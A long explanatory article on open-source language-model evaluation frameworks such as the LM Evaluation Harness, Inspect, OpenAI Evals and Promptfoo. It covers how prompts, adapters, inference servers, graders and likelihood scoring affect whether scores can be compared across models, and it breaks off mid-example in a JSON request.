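# Open-source evaluation frameworks for language models: which models they can score and how far the scores can be compared

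## What an evaluation framework does and how it reaches a model

An evaluation framework is software that gives a language model test questions, grades its answers and records the result. Researchers, companies and government institutes use these frameworks to measure how well models answer science questions, write code or follow instructions, and to compare models with one another. Several of the main frameworks are open source, so anyone can read and rerun the code behind a score. Two well-known ones are the LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

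Companies need comparable scores to choose which language model to build on, and safety testers need them to find out whether a new model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. People without a stake in the result also need them to check the scores that developers publish at release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025) that independent runs matched the developers' scores on at least one popular test. Agreement on how to make such comparisons is recent. In early 2026, the US standards institute NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

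### One question's path through a framework

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions, each with four possible answers. Its dataset stores each question with the options and the correct answer. An evaluation framework first turns each item into a prompt, the text that goes to the model. In the LM Evaluation Harness, a short configuration file controls this step. The harness's *Concepts & Architecture* lists fields for the prompt, the correct answer and, for multiple-choice tests, the options.

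Even here, the frameworks use different prompts. Epoch AI compared four published implementations. One prompt ended with an instruction to think step by step, and another required a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a downloadable model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That difference is about twelve of the 198 questions, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by as much, so the prompt may have had no effect.

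Other tests look far more sensitive to wording. Across eight models and three benchmarks in *The Wording Effect* (2026), accuracy under different valid phrasings of the same problems spans 74.7 percentage points on average, and the models lose more correct answers than they gain when problems are rephrased. That span is the gap between the worst and best cases, so a single rewording will typically shift accuracy by less, but the result is still a reason to doubt scores based on one phrasing.

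The prompt is part of the test setup, which also includes the model's tools, memory, settings and budget. The rest of the setup matters most when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Epoch AI found that switching the program that runs the agent changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

The prompt then goes to a model adapter, the part of the framework that translates requests into the form a particular provider or local program accepts. A provider is any company that offers a model through a network interface, or API. Some providers, called hosts, serve other developers' open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a single adapter for these "OpenAI-compatible" endpoints reaches nearly all of them.

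An OpenAI-compatible interface may not apply every setting that a framework sends. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer through which Claude models accept OpenAI-style requests ignores the random seed and the reasoning-effort setting without returning an error. The resulting score can then look as though those settings had applied. On newer Claude models, the layer does return an error for any temperature below 1, which rules out the LM Evaluation Harness's default of 0 for models behind an API. The choice of interface can also make a large difference to scores. Epoch AI says the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard OpenAI one on tau-bench, a test of agents that talk to simulated customers.

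Before the text reaches the model, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different model families use different tokenizers. The model then computes a probability for every token that might come next. Frameworks usually work with the logarithm of that probability, called the log-probability or logprob, because the logprobs of successive tokens add up to the logprob of the whole passage.

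A base model has been trained only to continue text. A chat-tuned model has been trained further to answer messages presented in a fixed layout. Its chat template produces this layout by using markers to combine a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "system", into one string of text. With the wrong template, a model will often still answer, but less well, and it is hard to tell why from the average score alone.

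An inference server is the program that runs the model and answers requests for it; vLLM and Ollama are two common ones. The choice of server can change a model's results, though testers tend to treat servers as interchangeable. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small models in five ways, with random sampling switched off. They used plain Hugging Face code as the baseline and averaged the differences from it over fourteen measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Under Ollama, which also uses a converted copy of the weights, Llama 3.2 differed from its baseline by 0.055. Under vLLM, Llama 3.2 differed by only 0.001 and Qwen 2.5 by 0.025. So running two models on the same server does not guarantee that the server affects both equally.

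Default settings produce more obvious differences. In the same experiments, vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens by default, while Ollama set no limit. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller on large models.

A tester who uses a model through a host cannot see how the host runs it. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some of the variation arose because rate-limit errors counted as wrong answers or because replies broke off below the advertised length. On one route to gpt-oss, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels.

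A grader then scores what the model returns. In generation scoring, the model writes an answer and the grader marks the text. The grader may extract the letter of a multiple-choice answer with a search pattern, run the model's code against tests, or pass the answer to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. In likelihood scoring, the framework supplies the possible answers instead of having the model write one, and compares the probabilities the model gives them.

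In generation scoring, the grader can miss a correct answer because of how the model phrased it. In *AuditKIT*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 film-review snippets to label as positive or negative. Llama 2 13B scored 0.58 when the whole output had to match the label. When they added a step that extracted the label from the surrounding text, the same outputs scored 0.91. Qwen 2.5 14B rose from 0.90 to 0.96 and overtook Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed at 0.93. The differences between models after extraction were not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes of its own results that a model can score below random guessing if the required format is strict enough.

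The log comes last and cannot alter a score, but what it records determines whether anyone can later find out why two scores differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that testers keep every input and output along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. In the label-extraction case, saved outputs let a tester regrade the answers without rerunning the models. But Arora and colleagues had not kept the marks for individual questions, so they could not run the paired statistical test that suits three models answering the same questions.

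### Three levels of access

A tester's control over this path depends on what the framework can reach, and is greatest when it can reach the weights. A tester who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probability the model assigns to any text, choose the numerical precision, the template and the server, and keep the file to rerun the same model years later.

A completions endpoint continues raw text and may return the log probability (logprob) of each token. OpenAI's *Completions*, the reference for one such interface, includes a field for these logprobs. Likelihood scoring compares answers written by the tester. To compare "Paris" with "Lyon" as endings of "The capital of France is", the framework sends both sentences and reads the logprob of the last word in each, so the endpoint must return logprobs for the prompt. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* therefore requires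 support for two options, "logprobs" and "echo", the second of which returns the prompt together with the completion. NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* also requires the model's tokenizer files, which the framework needs to find the token where the question ends and the candidate answer starts. Likelihood scoring suits base models, which may not follow an instruction to reply with a letter.

A chat endpoint takes a list of messages and returns a reply. The provider applies the chat template, out of the tester's sight. OpenAI's chat interface can return logprobs, but only for tokens the model writes, and Anthropic's compatibility layer returns none. That is why lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend* restricts likelihood tests to completions endpoints. One exception is the chat interface of Weights & Biases, which hosts open-weight models and has fields for both prompt logprobs and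 echo.

The middle level has almost disappeared for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI names only three models for its completions endpoint, all of them old, and *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a list on a third-party site, gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. But anyone with the hardware can serve an open-weight model through their own completions endpoint. The same open-weight model can be available at any of the three levels, and a tester who rents it from a host may get only a chat endpoint even though the weights are public.

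| Access | Likelihood scoring | Generation scoring | Fixed version | Control of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone who keeps the files | Full, including precision, chat template and inference server |
| Completions endpoint with logprobs | Yes, if it returns logprobs for the prompt | Yes | Only while the operator keeps the model and server unchanged | Exact prompt text and the sampling settings on offer |
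| Chat endpoint | Usually no | Yes | Only while the provider keeps the model and server unchanged | Messages, plus whichever settings the provider accepts |

The column on fixed versions matters because outsiders cannot rerun an old test with a corrected grader or a new prompt once a provider has withdrawn a model such as gpt-4-0613. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for a batch of models that included gpt-4-0613 and o1-2024-12-17. A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's completions interface includes a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind the model, so that users can notice such changes, but in Anthropic's compatibility layer that field is always empty.

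### What it means for a framework to support a model

Three questions hide in the claim that a framework "supports" a model, and the answers often differ.

A framework needs an adapter to run a model, and the common request format has made adapters easy to write. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a tester can send the same test to a model from OpenAI, one from Google or a local copy of Llama by changing the model's name in a one-line command.

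Whether a framework can run a test on a model depends on the level of access it has to that model. It can run GPQA Diamond on a Claude model in a version that asks for a written answer, but not the usual form of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short passage, because that form needs probabilities that the interface does not provide.

The hardest question by far is whether one model's score can be compared with another's, partly because the answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. The International Network's guide recommends grading every model the same way in all cases, but keeping prompts and settings constant only for some comparisons and adapting them to each model when the aim is to find out what it can do at its best. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly says that controlled comparisons should keep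 tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared setup or a small set of setups chosen in advance. For claims about a model's capability, it calls for the strongest credible setup for that model.

Giving every model the same prompt removes one source of difference between their scores but may introduce another, because a prompt can suit some models better than others. Anthropic warns users coming from OpenAI's interface that a heavily adjusted prompt is probably tuned to OpenAI's models and may need rework for Claude. Similarly, if a test's author refined the prompt on one company's model, other companies' models may be at a disadvantage.

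The nonprofit evaluator METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, faced this problem when it expanded its task set and moved from an earlier framework, Vivaria, to Inspect. According to OpenAI, METR reported the change and then re-evaluated models under the new setup.

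## OpenAI Evals: a framework built around one company's interface

OpenAI has used the name Evals for two products, an open-source framework from 2023 and a hosted service on its own platform that it scheduled to close on November 30, 2026. Both could score models from other companies, but OpenAI designed them around its own interface. Any other model had to accept questions in OpenAI's format or needed an adapter to translate them.

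### The 2023 repository

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository's creation date as January 23, 2023. The repository contains software for running tests and a registry of tests. A simple test requires no new code, only a data file with one question per line and a short YAML configuration file that names the data and one of the framework's existing graders.

A toy test on Thought Eddies, a programming blog, follows this pattern. Each line of the data holds a question, stored as a list of messages in OpenAI's chat format, and an "ideal" answer. One question gives the model a sentence containing an address and asks for the street and city in JSON, a common format for structured data. The configuration file selects a grader that compares the reply with the ideal answer as JSON.

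*Source Code Overview*, an automated analysis from May 2025, counted 516 YAML files and 330 Python files in the repository's main code. Some of the YAML files describe models or groups of tests, so their count does not equal the number of tests. The analysis also counted 644 data files, averaging only three lines each. These files are pointers to the actual questions, which a tester downloads separately.

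Outsiders could contribute tests to OpenAI Evals. Contributors release their questions under the permissive MIT licence, and OpenAI reserves the right to use the data to improve its products. A model trained on a test's questions may score higher without being any better at the task. The clause is not evidence that OpenAI trained on contributors' questions, and its competitors could have downloaded the same public questions. A high score on a registry test is therefore weak evidence that any company's model is good at the task.

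To run a test, the user types `oaieval` followed by the names of a model and a test. Tessl's *openai evals* quotes the documentation's example, `oaieval gpt-3.5-turbo test-match`. A second command, `oaievalset`, runs a group of tests. According to the README, the project's introductory page, users first need to get an OpenAI API key. OpenAI says `oaieval` works by default with any model on its API.

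Some of the default settings date from a time when models answered quickly. The framework sends questions on ten parallel threads, each of which times out and restarts after 40 seconds. A current reasoning model can spend minutes on a hard question, and a large model on a modest local machine may be even slower. Some questions might therefore never finish under the default limit. OpenAI's instructions suggest a longer limit for tests with long prompts and answers.

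The documentation's example, which uses gpt-3.5-turbo, is also dated. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives October 23, 2026 as that model's shutdown date. Retirements can also break tests of other companies' models, because some tests in the registry use a GPT model as a participant or grader. For example, the default game master in the 20 Questions test, gpt-4-turbo-preview, went offline on March 26, 2026.

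### Does it score only OpenAI models?

OpenAI called *Evals* "a framework for evaluating OpenAI models" in the original README, which survives in an outside developer's copy of the repository. That description was accurate at first and is still common, but in a later version of the README, OpenAI says the framework can evaluate "any system", including chains of prompts and agents that use tools.

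Several of the software lists that Ecosyste.ms links to the project still use the description from before the change. The newer README also still describes the registry as a way to test "different dimensions of OpenAI models".

OpenAI Evals can score models other than OpenAI's, but testing them can take more work. To test an OpenAI model, the tester only has to name it on the command line. Any other model needs an adapter, which the tester has to write unless the framework already includes one. The README's instructions also require an OpenAI API key and make no exception for people who only want to test a model on their own computer.

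### The Completion Function Protocol

The framework's original adapters follow a specification, OpenAI's *The Completion Function Protocol*. A completion function is a Python object that the framework calls with a prompt and, optionally, settings. The prompt is either a string or a list of messages in OpenAI's chat format, each with a role and content. The object must return a result with a `get_completions` method, which returns a list of strings. The list usually contains one string, the model's answer.

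To work with the existing tests, an adapter has to handle prompts given either as a single string or as a list of messages. OpenAI supplies a helper function that turns a list of messages into one string for programs that accept only text.

Adapters are easy to write because the specification requires so little of them. However, it doesn't provide for token probabilities in the result, so an adapter that follows it supports generation scoring and not likelihood scoring. Even a base model has to write out an answer that the grader can recognise. The specification also doesn't require an adapter to use the settings it receives. If an adapter ignores the temperature, for instance, the test will still run without an error.

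The adapter that Thought Eddies wrote for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, does discard them. Anthropic's interface takes the system message in a separate field, so the adapter removes it from the list, sends the rest to Claude and returns the reply. It also limits every reply to 1,024 tokens. The author describes the code as "quick and dirty", and it is adequate for learning how the framework works. In a comparison with GPT-4, though, a temperature setting could apply to GPT-4 but not to Claude, and only Claude's long answers might be cut short.

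An adapter for a local model can be about as short. This sketch uses Hugging Face's transformers library to run a chat-tuned model from a folder on the tester's computer:

```python
from transformers import pipeline
from evals.api import CompletionFn, CompletionResult

class LocalResult(CompletionResult):
    def __init__(self, text):
        self.text = text

    def get_completions(self):
        return [self.text]

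class LocalModel(CompletionFn):
    def __init__(self, folder, **kwargs):
        self.run = pipeline("text-generation", model=folder)

    def __call__(self, prompt, **kwargs):
        if isinstance(prompt, str):
            prompt = [{"role": "user", "content": prompt}]
        output = self.run(prompt, max_new_tokens=512, do_sample=False)
        return LocalResult(output[0]["generated_text"][-1]["content"])
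```

The tester saves this as `local.py` in the framework's folder of completion functions and gives the model a name in a registry file:

```yaml
local/my-model:
  class: evals.completion_fns.local:LocalModel
  args:
    folder: ./my-model
```

The command `oaieval local/my-model test-match` then runs the same test as the documentation's example. On a slow machine, the tester would probably also set `EVALS_THREADS=1`, so that ten questions do not run on one processor at once, and raise `EVALS_THREAD_TIMEOUT` well above 40 seconds.

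Several decisions in the sketch can affect the score. The sketch turns off random sampling regardless of the test's settings, and it stops after 512 new tokens, which would cut off most answers from a reasoning model. When a test supplies plain text, the sketch presents it as a user's message, and the library then applies the model's chat template. A base model usually has no such template, so its adapter should instead use OpenAI's helper to turn messages into plain text. None of these choices appears in the command, and two testers who wrote different adapters could report different scores for the same model on the same test.

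### Why Solvers replaced completion functions

A completion function receives a finished prompt written by the test's author. OpenAI's developers came to see this as a source of bias. In their documentation for a later design, which Thought Eddies quotes, they wrote that such a prompt "often privileges a particular kind of Solver over others". For example, an author who develops a test with chat models tends to write prompts that work best for chat models.

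If a prompt ends by asking for a single letter, a chat-tuned model will usually reply with one. A base model may write another instruction instead, since that is a plausible continuation. If the prompt includes a few solved questions, each followed by its answer letter, the base model will probably give a letter too. Without these examples, part of the gap between the two models' scores comes from the form of the question.

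In the later design, the test provides a task description and the conversation so far. A separate piece of code, the Solver, adapts them to a particular model, which keeps model-specific code out of the test. The Solver can add solved examples for a base model or prompt a chat model to reason before it answers.

This moves the choice of prompt from whoever writes the test to whoever writes the Solver, who can still favour one model. A team that works for a week on the Solver for its own model and an hour on a rival's will get scores that reflect the difference. But the effect is now easier to measure, because a tester can run the same model on the same test with two Solvers.

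OpenAI kept the older design, the Completion Function Protocol, alongside Solvers, and the README still directs users to it for agents and chains of prompts. The idea of Solvers has lasted longer outside the project. Inspect credits OpenAI Evals with introducing Solvers and describes its own as a development of them.

### A setting that did not carry over

In March 2024, the framework gained a Solver for models hosted by Together AI. The contributor, thesofakillers (2024), explained in *TogetherSolver*, pull request 1502, that Together accepts requests from OpenAI's Python library, so the Solver could reuse most of the code for OpenAI's models. The reviewer who merged it noted that it opened the framework to many more models, including Llama and Mixtral.

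However, the Together Solver does not support logit bias. Logits are the scores from which a model computes each token's probability, and a higher logit means a higher probability. OpenAI's interface lets the user add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. If the user adds a large enough number to the logits for A, B, C and D, the model will almost always begin its answer with one of those letters.

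The request has to identify each token by its number in the model's vocabulary. OpenAI publishes a library, tiktoken, that gives these numbers for its models. Together's models come from many developers and use different tokenizers, so the Solver can't look up the numbers in a single library. For the same reason, thesofakillers left out the check that a prompt fits within the model's context length, the amount of text the model can process at once.

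On a multiple-choice test that accepts only a bare letter, a GPT model with logit bias would rarely lose a mark over the form of its answer. A Llama model without it might begin with "The correct answer is" and lose the mark even if it goes on to choose the right option. A fair comparison would need to run both models without logit bias and extract the letter from each response.

An OpenAI-compatible interface does not solve this problem, because two models can accept requests with the same fields and still be likely to use token ID 1,000 for different pieces of text.

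### How active the project is now

OpenAI seems to have stopped, or nearly stopped, developing the repository. When Ecosyste.ms last checked it, in May 2025, the most recent code change was from December 18, 2024, and 145 issues were open. Enterprise DNA, a software directory, lists a later update, on April 14, 2026, but this is weak evidence of new work because GitHub's update date can change when someone edits a project's description. On November 21, 2026, OpenAI's version on the Python Package Index was 3.0.1.post1.

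In the README, OpenAI invites new tests and says its staff actively review them, but it also says the project is not accepting tests with custom code. One list on Ecosyste.ms describes the framework as no longer maintained for new tests but still widely used as a reference.

OpenAI has published later test code in other repositories. *Simple evals* is a lighter collection that uses plain instructions and no solved examples, because OpenAI considers this closer to how people use the models. In its README, OpenAI describes some other prompting methods as left over from the days of base models, much the same concern that led to Solvers. OpenAI does not actively maintain this collection either, and says it is not a replacement for the 2023 framework. A third repository, *Frontier Evals*, contains tests of advanced capabilities, each with its own instructions for setting up models.

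Anyone can still download the 2023 framework, read its tests and run them. But testers will probably have to update adapters without help, possibly including the one for OpenAI's own recent models. I think that is a good reason to start a new comparison between companies with a framework that has active maintainers.

### The hosted Evals service

OpenAI launched the hosted service in 2024. It let users run tests without the command line and kept their tests and results on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI's *Working with evals* explains the service through a test in which a model sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other". The user describes the format of the data, picks a grader and uploads a file of tickets, each with a label checked by a person. The user then starts a run by naming a model and supplying a prompt with a slot for the ticket. The service inserts each ticket in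 turn, and the grader checks whether the model's answer matches the label exactly.

The results list errors separately from failures. This can keep a rate-limit error from being counted as a wrong answer, which happened in some of Epoch AI's tests.

The service could evaluate models from other companies in two ways, the older of which was through a custom endpoint. When OpenAI released an API for the service, The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing* reported that outside models had to support the chat completions format. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* still required an interface compatible with OpenAI's chat completions, along with a secure web address and an API key, whether the model came from another provider or ran on the user's own server. A base model that offers only a completions endpoint therefore could not be connected.

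OpenAI added built-in access to outside models on October 6, 2025, when *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced a set of tools for building agents. The service offered models from Google and Anthropic, and others through the hosts Together and Fireworks. OpenAI reached them all through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. Anthropic's models ran on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, so a question for Claude went through both OpenRouter and Amazon. Either company could in principle have changed a setting, and the tester would have had trouble finding out.

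Users did not need a key for these models, and OpenAI paid for them up to a monthly limit, which ranged from $5 in the lowest eligible usage tier to $200 in the highest. If a model costs $10 per million output tokens, and the cost of prompts is ignored, $5 buys 500,000 tokens, or about 2,500 for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. That is enough for one pass with fairly short reasoning, but not for the repeated runs needed to measure how much the score varies by chance. The highest limit would pay for forty such passes.

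Neither route supported tool calls, the requests through which a model searches the web, runs code or uses other software. The service could therefore compare how a GPT model and Claude sorted support tickets, but not how well they used tools as agents, even though OpenAI had announced the feature as part of a toolkit for agents.

### The closure and what users could take with them

On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the service, just under eight months after adding built-in access to outside models. Existing tests would become read-only on October 31, and the dashboard, API and graders would shut down on November 30.

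OpenAI appears to have kept to these dates. Its guide to the service still gave them on November 24, and Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, repeated them on December 1. A postponement is therefore unlikely, but neither source directly confirms that the service is off. Gonzales also warns that, for teams that had built the service into their release process, a test that never ran is harder to notice than one that failed, especially if the process still reports success.

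Users could download the results of completed runs as a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line. Exporting the tests themselves was harder. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the migration guide mentioned a button for exporting a test in a form ready to run elsewhere, but that the menu for it did not exist and the only export available was the JSONL file. Another participant replied that the JSONL file did not contain enough to recreate a test, and that not every type of test could be exported in runnable form.

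In the next version of the guide, OpenAI (2026) describes how to rebuild a test by hand, which it says does not require an export feature. The user copies the prompts, test cases and grading rules into a new configuration file and runs everything again. OpenAI warns that scores based on text similarity may differ in the new system, and that users should check any rebuilt grader, especially a judge model, before relying on it. So a team that scored one model on the hosted service in September cannot safely compare that score with a rival's score from the new system in December. It would need to run both models again, if both are still available.

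### Promptfoo, the recommended replacement

The replacement that OpenAI recommends is Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing AI applications and probing them for security weaknesses. A Promptfoo test is a single file that lists prompts, models, test cases and the conditions that an answer must meet. A version of the support-ticket test might look like this, with the capitalised words standing for the names of models:

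```yaml
prompts:
  - "Is this ticket about Hardware, Software or Other? One word only. {{ticket}}"
providers:
  - openai:chat:GPT_MODEL
  - anthropic:messages:CLAUDE_MODEL
  - ollama:chat:LOCAL_MODEL
tests:
  - vars:
      ticket: "The office printer jams on every page."
    assert:
      - type: equals
        value: Hardware
```

Promptfoo sends the same ticket to all three models and shows the answers side by side. OpenAI's model has no special status in the file, and a user can delete its line to compare only the other two. Teams can keep the file with the rest of their code, so they still have the test if a hosted service closes.

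Despite the neutral layout, the models may receive different text. Promptfoo lets testers access Claude with the login from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to Promptfoo's documentation, the program then adds a required system message to every request, before the tester's own, telling the model that it is Claude Code. A GPT model in the same test would not receive this message. The effect on a ticket-sorting test is probably small, but it could be larger in a test of writing style or of how a model describes itself.

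On March 9, 2026, almost three months before it announced the closure of its own service, OpenAI (2026) said that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to continue the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the program would remain open source and would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". They said that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that 130,000 were active each month.

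This puts OpenAI in charge of a tool that compares its models with those of its competitors. The best reason to trust the tool anyway is that its code is public. Anyone can read how it builds a request for Claude and grades the reply, and testers can run it without sending the results to OpenAI. If OpenAI slanted the grading, competitors would have a strong incentive to find and publicise the change, and users could continue from an earlier copy of the code. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep the tool neutral, because many of Promptfoo's users chose it to compare several companies' models. Support for a leading rival had not lapsed by May 30, more than two months after the announcement, when the documentation included detailed instructions for Claude Code.

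Neglect may be a bigger concern than deliberate slanting, because it is more likely and harder to spot. Support for a rival's new feature could arrive months late, or a default setting could suit GPT models because the developers test with those most often. The missing logit bias in the Together Solver put other models at a possible disadvantage without anyone intending it. Public code helps only if somebody examines the relevant part, and few teams choosing a model for customer support will read an adapter.

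OpenAI's record on maintenance is also a concern. It let activity on its 2023 framework dwindle, and it closed the hosted service soon after opening it to outside models. Promptfoo's founders promised in an announcement to keep supporting other providers, but users have no obvious way to enforce that promise.

Promptfoo still looks like a reasonable tool for a team choosing a model for its own product. The team can save the requests sent to each provider, and send a sample of the questions to each model directly to see whether the answers earn similar marks. If the tool were used for a public ranking of OpenAI's models against their competitors, readers would have reason to ask about Promptfoo's ownership even if every score were correct. A framework from a body that sells no models, such as Inspect, avoids this problem.

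## The LM Evaluation Harness: scoring by token probabilities

OpenAI built Evals for models that it runs itself and users reach over the internet. EleutherAI, which trains and publishes open-weight models, wrote the LM Evaluation Harness for testers who have the model's weights. Many of the harness's tests use likelihood scoring, which is always possible with the weights.

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used the harness for its public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. The software's introductory page, EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), lists NVIDIA and Cohere among the organisations that use it internally. The project is also more active than OpenAI Evals. The release record, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), dates version 0.4.12 to May 11, 2026, and EleutherAI has released a preview of version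 0.5.

### Three kinds of request

Under OpenAI's Completion Function Protocol, an adapter returns only text. An adapter for the harness can return probabilities too. EleutherAI's *Custom Model Backend*, a guide to writing one, asks for three methods:

- `loglikelihood` takes a context and a continuation, such as a question and one possible answer. It returns the log-probability of the continuation, and also whether the model would have written exactly that text if it always chose the most probable token.
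- `loglikelihood_rolling` takes a single text and returns the log-probability of all of it, which testers use to calculate perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.
- `generate_until` takes a prompt and settings, and returns what the model writes before it reaches a stop sequence or a length limit.

For a multiple-choice question, the harness sends one `loglikelihood` request per option. The adapter handles each model's tokenization, so test authors can work with ordinary text.

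A badly chosen stop sequence can invalidate a model's score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests on ten models. One of them, RedSage-Bench, stopped the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, produced a line break during its reasoning, so the test received an empty reply and recorded 0.0%. Without the stop sequence, and with an output limit long enough for it to finish, the same model scored 85.9%. The stop sequence probably did no harm with the models RedSage-Bench was designed for, which answered on the first line.

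### Running a model from its files

This command tests a fine-tuned model stored on the tester's own computer:

```bash
lm_eval --model hf \
    --model_args pretrained=/models/base,peft=/models/my-adapter \
    --tasks arc_easy,hellaswag
```

The `hf` option loads the model with Hugging Face's transformers library. The `pretrained` argument accepts a local folder or the name of a model on Hugging Face's site. The `peft` argument adds an adapter, which here means a small file of extra weights from fine-tuning. Running the command again without that argument scores the original model on the same questions with the same prompts, so the difference between the two scores mostly reflects the fine-tuning.

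The `revision` argument selects a saved version of a model. EleutherAI's example is Pythia-160M, one of its own small models, saved after 100,000 training steps. Researchers can use this argument to follow how an ability develops during training. Companies that sell access to a model rarely offer partly trained versions, so such tests are rare for closed models.

The harness also runs quantised models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. Adding `load_in_4bit=True` loads the weights at four bits each, and other arguments handle weights in the GPTQ and GGUF formats. The score applies to the quantised model, and the original may score higher. Unless the tester supplies the tokenizer for a GGUF model separately, the software tries to rebuild it from the GGUF file, which according to EleutherAI can take hours or hang forever.

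For larger models, the tester can switch to a faster inference program such as vLLM or SGLang. EleutherAI treats the transformers library as the reference, notes that vLLM's output occasionally differs from it, and supplies a script that compares the two. Masoudian and colleagues measured differences between servers, so the script is worth running before comparing a model on vLLM with one on transformers.

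The last route is a server, running on the tester's own machine or elsewhere, that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The tester chooses between `local-completions`, which supports all three kinds of request, and `local-chat-completions`, which supports only generation.

### How likelihood scoring picks an answer

Let *x* be the question and *a* a possible answer, which the tokenizer cuts into *m* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₘ. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

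$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(t_j \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes how the harness scores answer options by their token probabilities. The harness joins the question and an answer into one text and passes all but the last token through the model. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The harness keeps only the positions that predict tokens of the answer, looks up the probability of the actual token at each one, and adds the logarithms of these probabilities. It repeats this for each option and takes the one with the highest total as the model's choice.

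Suppose answer A has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The probability of the whole answer is 0.05, and its natural logarithm is about -3.0. Answer B has four tokens with a probability of about 0.37 each, so its log probability is about -4.0. By this rule, A counts as the model's answer.

The raw total tends to favour short answers because every extra token lowers it. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also describes this problem. A common remedy is to divide the total by the length of the answer. If A totals -3.0 over 10 characters and B totals -4.0 over 20, A scores -0.30 per character and B scores -0.20. B now scores higher, so the model's recorded answer changes from A to B even though its probabilities are the same.

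The harness also offers a rule based on mutual information, which subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. This corrects for answers that are common phrases in any context. If A on its own has a log-probability of -8.0 and B has -6.0, the question raises A by 5.0 and B by 2.0, so the choice goes back to A.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | -3.0 | -4.0 | A |
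| Divided by characters (10 and 20) | -0.30 | -0.20 | B |
| Minus log-probability without the question (-8.0 and -6.0) | 5.0 | 2.0 | A |

None of these rules is right for every test. Dividing by length can overcorrect, because the later words of a long answer are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. For example, "America" after "United States of" adds to the answer's length but barely lowers its probability.

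The unit of length matters when the models come from different companies. In the example, dividing by tokens gives -1.5 for A and -1.0 for B, so B wins. Another model might give each answer the same total as the first model did, but split B into two tokens. B would then score -2.0 and lose. Dividing by characters or bytes avoids this problem. The harness reports a length-normalised score as `acc_norm`. Biderman and colleagues describe it as dividing by bytes, while *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes it as dividing by characters. The two counts are equal for plain English text, but differ for accented letters, which usually take two bytes, and for most Chinese characters, which take three.

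The tester also has to decide what to put in the prompt. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness scores the full text of each answer. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the harness scores only the letters. This keeps answer length from affecting the score and takes less compute, because a single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all four letters. However, the model has to be able to follow the lettered format, and many small base models cannot.

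The cloze format also has a weakness, since it rewards a particular wording. A model that would write that a drug "lowers blood pressure" may still give a low probability to "reduces hypertension". *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* notes that likelihood scoring in general has this problem, because two phrasings with the same meaning consist of different tokens and can get different scores.

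### Why chat endpoints cannot run these tests

Likelihood scoring needs the probability of text that the tester wrote. When the harness uses a completions endpoint, it sends the question and one possible answer together, in a request much like this one:

```json
{
  "model": "my-model",
  "prompt": "Question: What is the capital of France?\nAnswer: Paris",
  "max_tokens": 1,
  "temperature": 0,
  "logprobs": 1,
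  "echo": true
}
```

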